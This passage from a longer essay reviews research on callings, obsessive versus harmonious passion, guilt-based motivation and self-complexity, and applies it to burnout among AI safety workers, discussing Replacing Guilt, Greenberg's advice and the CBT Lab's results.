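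Dobrow and colleagues found no sign that a calling based on duty is more tiring than one based on enjoyment. Strain had a correlation of −0.24 with scales that emphasise duty, destiny or usefulness to society, and −0.19 with scales that emphasise passion and enjoyment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Job satisfaction had a somewhat weaker correlation with the duty scales (0.38) than with the passion scales (0.47). But most people who score high on one sort of scale also score high on the other, so the studies include few people who feel duty without enjoyment.

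Research on clergy suggests how a calling can both help and harm the same person. In a diary study that Dobrow and colleagues describe, Church of England clergy felt better when they were able to act on their calling, because they enjoyed the work for its own sake. In another study, church ministers with stronger callings worked longer hours and found it harder to stop thinking about work in the evening. They slept worse and had less energy the next morning. Difficulty switching off was also the most common complaint in the 2026 survey of people working on AI safety and similar causes.

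A calling may be hardest on people who can't follow it. Dobrow and colleagues expect such people to feel more stress, regret and frustration. In *When the stars align*, Tosti-Kharas and Dobrow (2021) followed 508 people in music for 11 years and found that the effects on their careers and lives depended on both feeling a calling and acting on it. This matters for AI safety because the best-known fellowships reject more than nine in ten applicants, many of whom presumably feel called to the work.

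### What zookeepers give up

Zookeeping is dirty, repetitive and poorly paid, and offers few promotions. People still volunteer for years and move across the country to do it, according to Longreads. To find out why, Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The call of the wild*, interviewed American zookeepers, developed hypotheses from the interviews, and tested them with a survey of zookeepers at 157 zoos.

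Many of the zookeepers felt they had been born to work with animals. Those with a stronger sense of calling found their work more meaningful (a correlation of 0.39) and identified more closely with other zookeepers. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty and to sacrifice money, comfort and time for it.

In BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices*, Jeff Thompson expressed alarm that zookeepers with a stronger calling earned less. He suggested that managers might pay them less because they knew these workers wouldn't quit. That is possible, but low pay may also drive out people who don't feel called, or lead those who stay to tell themselves they must be doing it for love. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

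Zookeepers with a calling also judged their employers more harshly. Thompson said that when they disagree with management, they feel "moral outrage" as well as disappointment. The same could easily happen at an AI company if a safety researcher thinks a rushed product launch puts everyone in danger. That outrage could be useful if the researcher is right, though a manager might see it as a nuisance.

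Stuart Bunderson thinks people can't get the benefits of truly meaningful work without the burdens. The zookeeper study doesn't show that this is true of work in general. He and Thompson chose zookeepers because their sense of calling was so strong, and the much larger meta-analysis suggests that many people with callings are under less strain than their colleagues.

### Why others expect more of them

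People may treat workers worse if they think the workers love their jobs. In *Understanding contemporary forms of exploitation* (Kim, Campbell and colleagues, 2020), participants thought it was more legitimate for a boss to demand extra unpaid work or tasks outside a worker's job description when they believed the worker was passionate.

Duke University's summary, *Love your job?* (2019), describes some of the studies, which had more than 2,400 participants in total. In one, people read about an artist whose boss wanted him to leave a day at the park with his family or clean the office bathroom. They thought these demands were more legitimate if the description said he was strongly passionate about his job. In another, participants found it more acceptable to exploit artists and social workers than shop assistants and debt collectors.

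Kim and colleagues traced these judgements to the beliefs that passionate workers would have volunteered for the task anyway and that the work is its own reward. Participants also inferred passion from mistreatment. Those who read about a PhD student whose supervisor insulted him and set unreasonable deadlines thought he must be more passionate than a student whose supervisor treated him well. The overall pattern was strongest among people who believe that the world is basically just, perhaps because they want to think that a badly treated worker is getting something in return.

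Most of this evidence consists of opinions about imaginary workers, so we can't use it to estimate how often real managers exploit anyone. But the same beliefs could affect Mara. If her manager assumes she would have tested the new model on Saturday anyway, he may not ask whether the test could wait until Monday. She may assume the same and not ask either.

### Activists who burned out

Activists are more like many AI safety workers than zookeepers are, because they want to prevent a harm and can rarely say they have finished. Cher Weixia Chen and Paul Gorski (2015) interviewed 22 social justice and human rights activists about burnout. Many described a culture of martyrdom, in which people admired self-sacrifice and felt guilty about looking after themselves. *Nobody's Paying Me to Cry* (2019), by Gorski and colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 American animal rights activists who had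 burned out. They talked about the pain of constantly thinking about animal suffering, but also about infighting and how activists treated one another.

These are small groups, and the 2019 study included only people who had burned out. To find out whether a culture of martyrdom causes burnout, researchers would also need to interview activists in the same organisations who were doing well, since some of them might describe the same culture. Still, activists who spent their days thinking about slaughterhouses blamed their burnout on colleagues as well as on animal suffering. If AI safety is similar, someone who burns out after years of thinking about extinction may have been worn down partly by their colleagues.

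### Guilt and values of one's own

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards, offers an explanation of why the same cause drains one activist and sustains another. It sorts motives by how fully a person accepts them as their own, from outside pressure to enjoyment.

Suppose Mara is writing up a safety test. If she does it only because her manager will be angry otherwise, her motivation is external. If she would feel like a bad person if she stopped, it is introjected, meaning she has absorbed a demand without really agreeing with it. Her motivation is identified if she thinks the report matters, and integrated if writing it also fits her other values. It is intrinsic if she likes writing reports. Deci and Ryan call external and introjected motives controlled, and the others autonomous.

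Autonomous motivation needn't be selfish or pleasant. Someone who gets up at night to look after a sick parent may be acting autonomously even though she would rather be asleep. Deci and Ryan think people do best when they feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. A mission could meet all of these needs, but guilt may make people feel controlled even when the cause is good.

Psychologists usually measure these motives by asking people to rate a list of reasons for doing something. In *When Helping Helps* (2010), Netta Weinstein and Ryan also ran an experiment in which some participants decided how to share a few dollars with a stranger, while others had to give amounts the researchers chose. Giving more money made people feel better only if they had been free to choose. This suggests that pressure can take the pleasure out of helping, at least when only a few dollars are involved,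 but the experiment didn't test how years of pressure affect someone's health.

Workplace research has found similar results. *Feeling Good, Doing Good, and Getting Ahead* (Liao, Su and colleagues, 2022) pooled research on employees who want to help others. According to a summary by UNSW BusinessThink, *The power of being nice*, it found that this motivation generally benefits wellbeing, performance and career success. The size of the benefits depended partly on how autonomous the motivation was. *Paths to the Light and Dark Sides of Human Nature* (Donald, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2021) linked autonomy to more helpful behaviour, and control to more antisocial behaviour. So people who feel free to choose a cause may also treat their colleagues better.

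Logan Strohl argues that effective altruists burn out because they spend too long serving the values they think they should have. This explanation closely resembles introjection. Strohl arrived at it mainly through introspection, so research on guilt and pressure in other groups gives it some independent support. But guilt and sincerely held values are hard to separate in practice. Someone who truly values preventing catastrophe will probably also feel guilty when they miss a deadline, and may not know which motive led them to work.

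### Passion that fits a life, and passion that takes it over

In 2003, the Canadian psychologist Robert Vallerand and his colleagues applied similar ideas to passion, which they defined as a strong inclination towards an activity that a person loves, values and spends a lot of time on. A harmonious passion fits in with the rest of someone's life, and they can put it down when they need to. An obsessive passion controls them, often because their self-esteem or acceptance by others depends on it.

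Harmonious and obsessive passion differ in how fully someone has made the activity part of their identity (Curran, Hill and colleagues, 2015). A cellist with a harmonious passion plays because she wants to, and she also sees herself as a sister and a keen cook. A cellist with an obsessive passion may love the music just as much, but she feels worthless on days when she doesn't practise.

Vallerand measures harmonious and obsessive passion with a questionnaire. People rate how much they agree with statements about an activity, such as that it is in harmony with other things in their life, or that they have difficulty controlling their urge to do it. Each kind gets its own score, so a person can be high on both. One of the statements used to measure obsessive passion is that the activity is the only thing that really turns them on, which is close to the factual form of the sole-source claim.

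In *The psychology of passion*, Curran and colleagues pooled 94 studies with 1,308 separate results. Harmonious passion was associated with good mood, absorption in the activity and better performance. Obsessive passion was associated with some good things, such as energy, but also with bad moods and rumination (repeatedly going over the same thoughts). People may cling to obsessive passion because it gives them energy.

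Most of these results are correlations too, but Vallerand and colleagues (2010) followed 258 nurses in Quebec for six months. Nurses with more obsessive passion for their work came to feel more conflict between work and the rest of their lives, which predicted an increase in burnout. Those with more harmonious passion became more satisfied with their work, which predicted a decrease. The researchers measured passion first, so burnout is less likely to have caused it, but something else, such as an anxious temperament, could still explain both the passion and the burnout.

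Another study tested whether obsessive passion leads people to persist when they shouldn't. Vallerand's team asked cyclists in Quebec about their passion for cycling, and later checked who was still riding on icy, snowy roads in winter. The winter riders had more obsessive passion. Anna Salamon worries that people who push very hard are slower to notice when a project has stopped making sense, and a researcher who can't bear to stop may keep going out of the same obsessive passion.

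St-Louis, Carbonneau and Vallerand (2016) studied passion for a cause among volunteers, including some on humanitarian missions abroad. Volunteers with more obsessive passion neglected their own needs more and were more likely to report injuries. Those with more harmonious passion were more satisfied with their work. Both groups worked for the same cause, so the importance of the work doesn't explain the difference.

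Long hours alone don't show that someone is obsessed. Ben Pace sometimes works 70 hours a week on things he wants to build, but an outsider can't tell whether his passion is obsessive. One clue would be what happens when flu forces him to stop working.

### When people also enjoy the work

Adam Grant, an American organisational psychologist, tested whether the wish to help others motivates people more when they also enjoy their work. The claim that reducing existential risk is the only source of meaning and motivation makes enjoyment look like a distraction, so his results bear directly on what that claim implies in practice.

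In the first of two studies published in 2008, Grant asked 58 firefighters how much they were motivated by helping people and how much by enjoying their work, then looked at how many hours of overtime they did. The wish to help was more strongly linked to overtime among firefighters who also enjoyed the job. In the second study, he asked 140 fundraising callers the same questions. Those who scored high on both motives raised more money over the following month, largely because they made more calls.

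The results suggest that the two motives strengthen each other. A caller who wants to help but hates phoning strangers may give up after a few rude replies, while one who enjoys chatting but doesn't care about raising money may spend half an hour on a single call. But Grant didn't randomly assign people to enjoy their work, and he studied only 58 firefighters. He also measured effort rather than wellbeing, and a firefighter who signs up for every extra shift may be on the way to burning out.

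His best-known experiment is stronger evidence about cause and effect. In *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance*, Grant, Campbell and colleagues (2006) had some fundraising callers spend a few minutes with a student whose scholarship came from the money they raised. Other callers read a letter from the student and talked about it, and a third group had no contact with him. A month later, the callers who had met him were spending 142% more time on the phone and raising 171% more money than before. The other two groups hadn't improved significantly.

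The groups were small, so the true effect may be much smaller. Still, the experiment suggests that people need some vivid sense of the good they are doing, and that a written account isn't always enough. The callers already knew they were raising money for a university, but spending a few minutes with one grateful student motivated them more than that knowledge did.

### Do several identities cushion failure?

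Friends and hobbies could protect people by keeping a failure at work from feeling like a failure of the whole person. The psychologist Patricia Linville proposed this in the 1980s. She used the term "self-complexity" for having many sides to oneself and keeping them distinct. Her theory predicts that a man who thinks of himself as a husband, a chemist and a goalkeeper will be less upset by a failed experiment, and less thrilled by a successful one, than a man who thinks of himself only as a chemist.

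Linville's early results supported her hypothesis. According to Locke's *H as a Measure of Complexity of Social Information Processing*, she found in 1985 and 1987 that people with less self-complexity had bigger mood changes after success or failure. When they had been through a lot of stress, they were also more prone to depression, flu and other illnesses.

Later researchers often failed to find the same thing. Rafaeli-Mor and Steinberg (2002), in *Self-Complexity and Well-Being*, combined 70 studies and found little evidence that self-complexity softens the effects of stress. They found more evidence that it dampens the effects of good events. On average, people with more self-complexity had slightly lower wellbeing, but results varied widely between studies.

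Locke argues that the usual measure is partly to blame. Participants choose traits that describe them in each of their roles, and researchers calculate a score from the patterns:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of traits that fall into each pattern, and the sum covers all the patterns. Suppose Mara considers eight traits and says whether each describes her at work and whether it describes her with her family. If four apply in both places and four in neither, two patterns are equally common and her score is 1. If two apply in both, two only at work, two only with her family and two in neither, four patterns are equally common and her score is 2.

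The score seems to capture how different her two roles are, but it also depends on how many traits she picks. If she picks 80% of a long list for each role, her score will be only about 1.4 even if the two descriptions are unrelated. A depressed person may pick more negative traits and fewer positive ones, which can change the scores for those traits without changing how separate their roles are. In three studies of his own, Locke found that the link between the measure and wellbeing disappeared once he corrected for this problem.

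Linville's idea could still be right, since a flawed measure can't disprove it. *Components of self-complexity as buffers for depressed mood* found some support for a revised version, and *Self-complexity and the authenticity of self-aspects* reports a two-week study that did find the cushioning effect. In that study, people's wellbeing depended more on how authentic their different sides felt than on how many they had. So a researcher who takes up pottery because a career adviser told her to diversify her identity may gain little from it.

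This is a weak basis for advising people in AI safety to take on more identities as insurance. It doesn't count against Bernard Williams's point that someone with only one project has no reason to go on if it fails, because Williams was writing about reasons and Linville about moods. A life outside work also has practical benefits, such as giving Mara a friend to ring if a lab rejects her.

### How far the results apply to AI safety

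The findings about guilt and obsessive passion probably apply best to AI safety workers, because they concern a person's relationship with their work rather than the cause itself. Researchers have found similar patterns among nurses, humanitarian volunteers and cyclists, and there is no obvious reason why people who study AI models would be different. The findings about exploitation probably apply too, especially in small organisations where everyone shares the mission and is reluctant to ask for overtime pay. Low salaries are less likely to be the problem at large AI companies, but well-paid researchers can still end up working every weekend.

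Grant's experiment with the scholarship student is harder to copy, because nobody can introduce a safety researcher to someone who would have died in a catastrophe that didn't happen. Researchers could meet people who have benefited from their work in more modest ways, such as an engineer who fixed a dangerous flaw because of their report. That might motivate them, but it wouldn't show them the benefit they are supposed to be working for under the save-the-world framing.

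The greatest difference is that many people in AI safety expect the disaster to kill them too if they fail. A zookeeper who resigns no longer has to worry about the animals, and a fundraiser's life doesn't depend on the next donation. Firefighters do risk their lives, but they are much safer at home and can end that risk by changing jobs. A safety researcher who quits is in as much danger as before, and she may even feel worse because she is no longer doing anything about it.

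Working to protect oneself and the people one loves, as Rob Bensinger wants to do, could be more stressful than any work in the studies of callings. It might also depend less on guilt. In self-determination theory, Bensinger's wish counts as a value he fully accepts as his own, even though it comes with fear. Researchers could test whether people with this motive cope better than people who feel they owe the work to humanity, but they would have to measure fear and guilt separately.

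Even if Linville was right that having several identities protects people, the danger from AI also limits that protection. Being a sister and a cellist may make it easier for a researcher to bear a rejected paper, because the rejection doesn't affect her brother or her music. But if she believes that AI may soon kill everyone, she will fear for her brother and her music as well as for herself.

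## What keeps people going, and would a looser framing cost anything?

Most of the advice that people in AI safety give one another about stress is about how to live with their beliefs about the danger, not how to change them. It ranges from essays on guilt to a 12-week group course. The course has the best data, though its organisers have never compared participants with similar people who got no help.

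### Replacing guilt

Nate Soares's *On caring* uses arithmetic to argue that there are more good causes than its readers could ever serve. He later wrote a series of essays, *Replacing Guilt*, for people who feel bad about that. The opening post describes some people who watch television for hours, feel terrible, and use the feeling to drive themselves the next day, and others who feel guilty whenever they stop working before they collapse. Soares considers guilt "both unhealthy and inefficient" as a source of motivation and wants people to remove it entirely.

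Matuschak, a software designer who took notes on the series, describes two of its tools clearly enough to try. Suppose Mara feels guilty because she spent Sunday playing video games instead of studying. She first says exactly what she should have done, down to the book and the chapter, and checks that she believes her answer. Then she asks what would happen if she dropped the obligation to study. She might find that she would fall behind on a technique she wants to use in her tests, which gives her a reason to study that comes from something she wants. If nothing she cares about would suffer, she can let the obligation go.

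Soares wants readers to do this with all their obligations and then ask where they would put their effort if there were nothing they "should" be doing. He expects many to find they still care about something larger than themselves.

Soares doesn't ask anyone to care less. Near the end of the series, he recommends desperation, recklessness and defiance, which he calls "dubious virtues" because each can easily become a vice. By defiance he means struggling to fix a broken world without stopping to wonder whether to. A reader could therefore follow the series and still work only to prevent extinction, as long as they did it because they wanted to.

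Soares's advice fits the research on self-determination theory, which finds that people generally do better when they act on values they accept as their own. But someone can easily relabel guilt as desire. One way to check is to look at the answers to the second question. If Mara has asked it about 20 obligations and never concluded that she could drop one, she is probably still treating them all as obligations.

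### Clean and dirty fuel

Spencer Greenberg gave Luisa Rodriguez similar advice, using a distinction he had heard from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. Dirty fuel is being harsh on yourself to get things done. Clean fuel is any motive, such as curiosity or the pleasure of working with a friend, that gets the work done without the psychological harm. Greenberg accepts that dirty fuel often works, at least for a while, and thinks people are afraid to give it up because they have always got things done that way.

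In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenberg therefore suggested experimenting on small things first. If Rodriguez is studying a subject only so that people won't look down on her, he suggests she ask whether she has any other reason to learn it. If she also finds it interesting, she can plan her learning around that interest, perhaps by choosing a project that excites her, even if a quicker method would do more to stop her looking ignorant. Then she can see whether she learned as much as usual. If she finds she has no other reason, Greenberg thinks that is worth knowing too.

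He also described an exercise by David Burns, a psychiatrist who helped popularise cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. Burns asks patients to imagine a dial that controls how strongly they feel an emotion, and to say where they would set it. Rodriguez had been drawn to the idea that intense fear was the correct response to the danger, but she immediately said she would turn her fear down to "much nearer to zero", though not all the way. The exercise may suit people who resist advice to calm down because they suspect the adviser wants them to feel nothing.

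Zerfas writes in Clearer Thinking's *How To Pursue Goals without Striving* (2026) that he used to be on edge for days after his company set its quarterly goals. He realised he was afraid of failing, and that the fear was keeping him awake. So he began to talk to himself as he would to a frightened friend, saying that the company might miss the goal and that he wouldn't turn on himself if it did. He reports that he now sleeps better and takes more risks.

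Zerfas claims that anyone who uses any dirty fuel is giving up both productivity and wellbeing, but his evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. He draws mostly on his own experience and on the 1,500 people who have chosen to attend the week-long meditation retreats he sells. He also mentions studies in which students who were kind to themselves after failing a test studied harder for the next one, but he warns that many psychology findings don't replicate. Greenberg says only that people might do just as well on clean fuel, which allows for exceptions such as someone who writes her best grant applications in a panic the night before they're due.

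### Finding some hope

One writer on the EA Forum thinks burnout in AI safety usually comes from a lack of hope rather than overwork, which is why some people take a few months off and come back feeling just as bad. Greenberg's survey suggests that "usually" is too strong. About twice as many respondents reported burnout as reported hopelessness or depression, so roughly half or more of those with burnout did not report either. Regaining hope may still help the others.

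The writer suggests that people first check whether they feel hopeless about everything or only about AI safety. Someone who feels hopeless about everything may be depressed for another reason. The writer advises people who feel hopeless only about AI safety to estimate how likely their own work is to help, and to stop doing it if the chance is too small to justify the effort. If the chance is small but the possible benefit is enormous, the advice is to look for an approach they enjoy, so that they at least have a good time if it fails.

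People can give too much weight to the chance of success when they choose work. In a hypothetical example, Mara can choose between a project with a 5% chance of saving 1,000 lives and one with a 90% chance of saving 20. The long shot saves 50 lives on average and the safer project saves 18. If she picks the safer project to keep her spirits up, she gives up most of the good she could expect to do. But if the long shot would leave her so dispirited that her chance of success fell by two-thirds, it would save only about 17 lives on average, and the safer project would be better.

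The writer also recommends spending one to three minutes a day imagining that the plan has worked, perhaps while brushing one's teeth. This could make people too optimistic about a bad plan, so it would help to estimate its chances before starting and ask a colleague to check the estimate.

Rodriguez's way of keeping herself going doesn't require optimism. She divides the possible futures into those where AI was never going to cause a catastrophe, those where nobody could have prevented one, and those where people's efforts make the difference. She can help only in the last group, so she acts as if she is in it and lets herself feel sad about the futures she couldn't have saved. Greenberg added that anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident, and that work can be worth doing without a high chance of success.

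For people who feel that nothing matters, he recommended behavioural activation, a treatment for depression that doesn't involve settling any philosophical question. Patients list activities they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy each one now, do it anyway, and rate how much they enjoyed it. They usually enjoy it more than they predicted. Similarly, some of Greenberg's survey respondents said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem. But people whose anxiety rose may have quit before the survey.

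### Less news and more friends

Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day, and many days he doesn't think even that is worth reading. He knows that people who work on AI need more news. He advises them to pick a few sources they trust and ignore the rest, because they don't have to keep checking if they know important news will reach them.

Greenberg disputes the idea that reading frightening news toughens people, citing a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of it. The friend checks the weather constantly and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe when he has checked the weather. Rodriguez pointed out that the comparison is imperfect, because flying is safe and advanced AI may not be. But refreshing a news feed doesn't make anyone safer from AI. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, a worrying article only reminds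 people of a danger they already knew about.

People who scroll through the news to relax need something else to do when they stop. Greenberg suggests activities they will be glad to have done, such as walking the dog or ringing a friend. He warns against replacing the scrolling with useful work, because they will still need a rest.

Many respondents to his survey advised newcomers to keep friends outside the field. Greenberg, who lives in New York, has been to social events in the San Francisco Bay Area where he couldn't have a conversation that wasn't about AI. Friends outside the field may think the subject is absurd, and he recommends telling them how the work feels without arguing over the facts. If a researcher says that she has to think about AI all day and finds it disturbing, most friends will sympathise whatever they believe about extinction, though Rodriguez wasn't sure that hers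 would.

In a philosophy Greenberg calls valuism, people work out what they value for its own sake and try not to neglect any of it for long. He thinks people feel a growing pull toward the values they neglect, and that this is one cause of burnout. He defends valuism partly by arguing that "you should" means nothing unless it refers to some goal, a claim many philosophers reject. But if his observation about neglected values is true, someone who believes in objective duties can still use it.

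Rodriguez described such a conflict. Part of her wanted to work 80 hours a week because it seemed the most moral thing to do, and another part wanted to be a mother. She imagined listening to the first part, thanked it for wanting her to be good, and decided to have a child anyway. She needed to grieve for the life she was giving up, and she thinks that if she hadn't, the first part would have kept telling her she was a bad person.

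### What organisations can do

CBT for anxiety often includes weighing the evidence for and against a fear. This helps a patient who thinks a friend dislikes her because of an unanswered text, but Greenberg thinks it is useless for someone who has spent years weighing the evidence about AI and concluded that the danger is real. A therapist who knows nothing about AI safety may mistakenly try it anyway. Some researchers also can't describe their work to an outsider because they have signed confidentiality agreements.

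Good evidence supports therapy in general. One therapist who works with effective altruists put its average benefit over no treatment at about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect by convention. A reader replied that an analysis of many reviews of therapy for depression had found 0.56, and 0.45 in reviews limited to more reliable studies. The therapist also said that a patient's relationship with the therapist predicts success better than the type of therapy does. If so, it may help to find a therapist who understands why the patient is afraid of AI, though that is a guess about what makes the relationship work.

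Julian Hazell proposed a vetted network of such therapists after finding the existing directories of limited use in his own search. A coach with nearly five years' experience replied that one directory for effective altruists lists 80 providers, and that outside conferences he had received perhaps a dozen enquiries from people in the movement. A shortage of therapists may therefore not be the main problem. People may not know the directory exists, or may put off asking for help. Greenberg's respondents advised getting help at the first signs of trouble, such as waking up stressed every day, rather than waiting for burnout.

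Hazell also suggested small peer groups, training for managers, and less admiration for being "hardcore". Another reader had worked in a different safety-critical industry, where people from rival organisations met regularly to discuss shared problems. He felt less alone with a difficult safety issue after attending, though the meetings weren't meant as emotional support. Groups like this also avoid a danger raised by another commenter, that people may rely on the same few colleagues for both research and mental health support.

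Managers could ask new staff to write down, before they start, what usually wears them out and what they plan to do about it. The reader who suggested this thought it would be easier to do before the daily work began, and that colleagues would then understand why someone was pulling back. These ideas are sensible and most would take little effort, but Hazell was unsure how much his own could achieve.

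### A group course and its results

The most developed programme is the CBT Lab, which the non-profit Rethink Wellbeing runs online for effective altruists and others trying to do a lot of good. According to Rethink Wellbeing (2026), a trained volunteer leads each group of four to six people, who meet for 90 minutes a week for eight weeks and once more in week 12. Between meetings they read a workbook and practise its techniques, which come from newer forms of CBT that include mindfulness and learning to accept difficult feelings. The course takes four to five hours a week. It is free, but participants pay a $200 deposit, which they get back if they attend eight of the nine sessions and fill in the surveys.

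*Effectiveness of "The CBT Lab", a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 218 participants from 2023 to 2025. The table shows how much they had changed by week 12. The first three rows are in standard deviations, where 0.5 usually counts as a medium-sized change.

| Measure | Change after 12 weeks, across the three years |
|---|---|
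| Positive mental health | Up 0.59 to 0.70 |
| Mental health problems | Down 0.46 to 0.53 |
| Productivity | Up 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Depression score, out of 24 | Down 1.9 to 2.6 points |

Anxiety also fell each year, but only the 2025 drop was too large to easily attribute to chance. Participants attended more than 80% of sessions on average. At least two of the seven researchers were on Rethink Wellbeing's core team in 2023.

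In 2023 Rethink Wellbeing planned a randomised trial for the following year, but the study it registered, *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program*, let people choose which version of the course to take. It compared those versions with each other and had no control group of people who took no course. Kuhlmeier and colleagues found no reliable differences between the three versions they analysed. The versions may all work equally well, none of them may do much, or the groups, of 37 to 57 people, may have been too small to reveal a difference.

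A control group matters because people tend to sign up when they feel unusually bad. Suppose someone's depression score drifts around an average of 8, and she applies in a month when it is 10. Three months later it will probably be back near 8, whether or not she took the course. That two-point drop is about as much as participants improved. Both Rethink Wellbeing and Kuhlmeier et al. say their results don't prove the course caused the improvement.

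A randomised trial of a related programme suggests what a fairer test of the CBT Lab might find. Researchers at three Canadian universities gave 54 undergraduates online peer support that taught acceptance and commitment therapy, one of the approaches the CBT Lab draws on, and put 53 others on a waiting list. The students who got the support became less stressed, anxious and depressed than the others, but no more engaged in their studies or satisfied with them. This makes the CBT Lab's effects on mental health more believable and its effects on productivity less so, although engagement and satisfaction are only a rough guide to how much students get done.

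In *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* (2024), Rethink Wellbeing reported that participants had gained the equivalent of eight working hours a week. Of these, 2.7 were extra hours worked, and the other 5.2 came from participants' own estimate that they were getting about 19% more done in the time. The average left out 11 of the 59 people who started, because they dropped out or didn't complete the final survey. If those 11 gained nothing, the average falls to about 6.4 hours. For someone who struggles to stop working, an extra 2.7 hours of work a week may not be an improvement.

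One reader asked whether promoting therapy as a way to get more done might add to the pressure that makes people ill. Sam Bernecker, who managed the programme, had answered a similar worry by saying that some effective altruists don't feel they deserve help for their own sake, and that mentioning productivity persuades them to join. The course then lets them work on the belief that they have to be productive to be worth anything. Using the argument that rest is worthwhile because it helps the mission to draw people in is reasonable if they no longer need that argument by week 12, but the published results don't show whether this happens.

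### Does the work need people who feel the stakes?

A writer on LessWrong goes much further than the CBT Lab. At 12, he decided to save the world because a lot of very smart people on a website said he should, and he describes the result as years of "guilt, unproductivity, and apathy". He now thinks it is fine to care about anything, whether that is trains, relationships or the number of happy people in the world, and that nobody's values are mistaken. He follows his curiosity and says he is much happier and more effective. He doesn't object to people saving the world if they want to.

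One of his critics, who recruits people for AI safety, replied that the world would probably end if everyone in the community took this advice. He opposed bullying people into helping, but he thought a community must respect people who help others more than those who don't, and that it was bad to tell people they were probably selfish deep down. Another reader, who had once been depressed for years over failing to live up to the values they wanted to have, said that somebody still has to do the work. They quoted John Adams, who wrote that he had to study politics and war so that his sons could study mathematics and philosophy, and their children painting and poetry.

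The critics are right that the writer claims too much when he says no values can be mistaken, because he then has no grounds for criticising someone who doesn't care whether other people live or die. But he doesn't need that claim to argue that a 12-year-old shouldn't organise his life around preventing extinction, or that an adult may decline to. The recruiter's warning about everyone taking the advice is also weaker than it sounds, because people who truly want to do the work would carry on. AI safety fellowships turn away most applicants, so the field could lose some reluctant ones and still fill its places, though it would suffer if the most talented were among them.

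A community can also honour people who help without making everyone else feel guilty. One commenter thought that rationalists and effective altruists reward helpfulness too little, encouraging sacrifices but offering little friendship or emotional support in return. When someone answered that virtue is its own reward, the commenter replied that this is easy to believe when one feels loved, and much harder when one is "tired, lonely and afraid". If that is right, a kinder community might get more work out of its members. It would have to be careful about what it admired, because honouring the longest hours would encourage the competitive overwork that Greenberg described.

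The reader who objected to Hazell's estimate of lost work raised the problem that, if people's distress and motivation both come from believing the work matters enormously, weakening that belief might relieve the distress but also take away the motivation.

This would be a strong argument against telling people that the stakes are lower than they are. It is much weaker against the rest of the advice, because a belief can have two effects and one can be reduced without the other. A surgeon who knows that her patient could die may be more careful because of it, but her hands may also shake. Training and experience can steady her hands, even though she still knows that the patient could die. Soares's questions about guilt, Greenberg's rules about news and the CBT Lab all try to reduce people's distress without asking them to believe that the stakes are lower. The reader agreed with most of Hazell's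 proposals and was explaining why the problem is difficult, not arguing for leaving people anxious.

Telling people that AI safety needn't be the centre of their lives is riskier, because some of them may then choose other work. Whether that is a net loss depends on how long the others stay. Suppose a stern message attracts 1,000 people who stay four years on average, for a total of 4,000 years of work. A gentler message that attracts only 900 will produce more if they stay about four and a half years on average. The gentler message would do worse if the 100 people it put off included the best researchers, or if the next two years mattered far more than later ones.

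Some people may also need the opposite advice. A LessWrong writer who wants more psychological support for the field thinks that many of its members push themselves too hard, but that others carry on as if nothing unusual were happening. Soares warns readers that advice that helps one person can harm someone with the opposite problem. For example, an essay on slowing down could help a researcher who hasn't taken a day off in months but harm one who hasn't finished anything in that time.

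### Do people with other sources of meaning do worse work?

The CBT Lab's surveys are the closest evidence on whether easing the pressure weakens people's commitment, and they show no sign that learning to manage guilt and perfectionism made participants care less. In 2024, one in five participants said the course had made them more committed to the ideas of effective altruism, and none said less committed. In 2025, Rethink Wellbeing reported that 30% felt more committed to their work in the movement.

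But the participants were reporting their feelings about the movement to an organisation within it, and anyone who had lost interest may have dropped out before the last survey. Commitment also isn't the same as good work, and for some participants the best outcome might have been to leave. The course doesn't ask anyone to find meaning elsewhere, so its results can't show what happens to people who do.

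Individual accounts differ. One respondent to a survey of effective altruists said they had loved their job working with children, but gave it up after reading and talking to people in the movement convinced them that they were needed elsewhere. They were then unproductive and unhappy for years, and found they could no longer do their old job as well. Asked to put a value on their impact, they wanted to enter minus $100,000. They thought that they, their colleagues and the world had all been better off when they were happy in a job the movement considered unimportant. By contrast, another commenter on the LessWrong post became much happier after setting out to save the world, and said they had chosen to do so for ethical reasons, not because it was fun.

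Studies of other jobs give some reason to expect that outside interests and enjoyment would help. Adam Grant's fundraising callers raised the most when they wanted to help and liked the work, and nurses whose passion for their job left room for the rest of their lives became less burned out over six months. But a nurse's output doesn't depend on a rare insight that might come to someone who thinks about nothing else. If AI safety depends on a few such insights, outside interests could help on average but harm the most important work.

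One of Hazell's readers asked what distinguished the people in Greenberg's survey who reported the fewest problems. The figures Greenberg presented don't answer that. Fellowships could find out by asking successful applicants, before they begin, how much of the meaning in their lives comes from AI safety. Two years later, experts who hadn't seen the answers could rate each person's research, and the organisers could check who was still in the field. They would need to ask at the start because a researcher whose project is failing may take up a hobby for consolation, and the hobby would then look like the cause of the failure.
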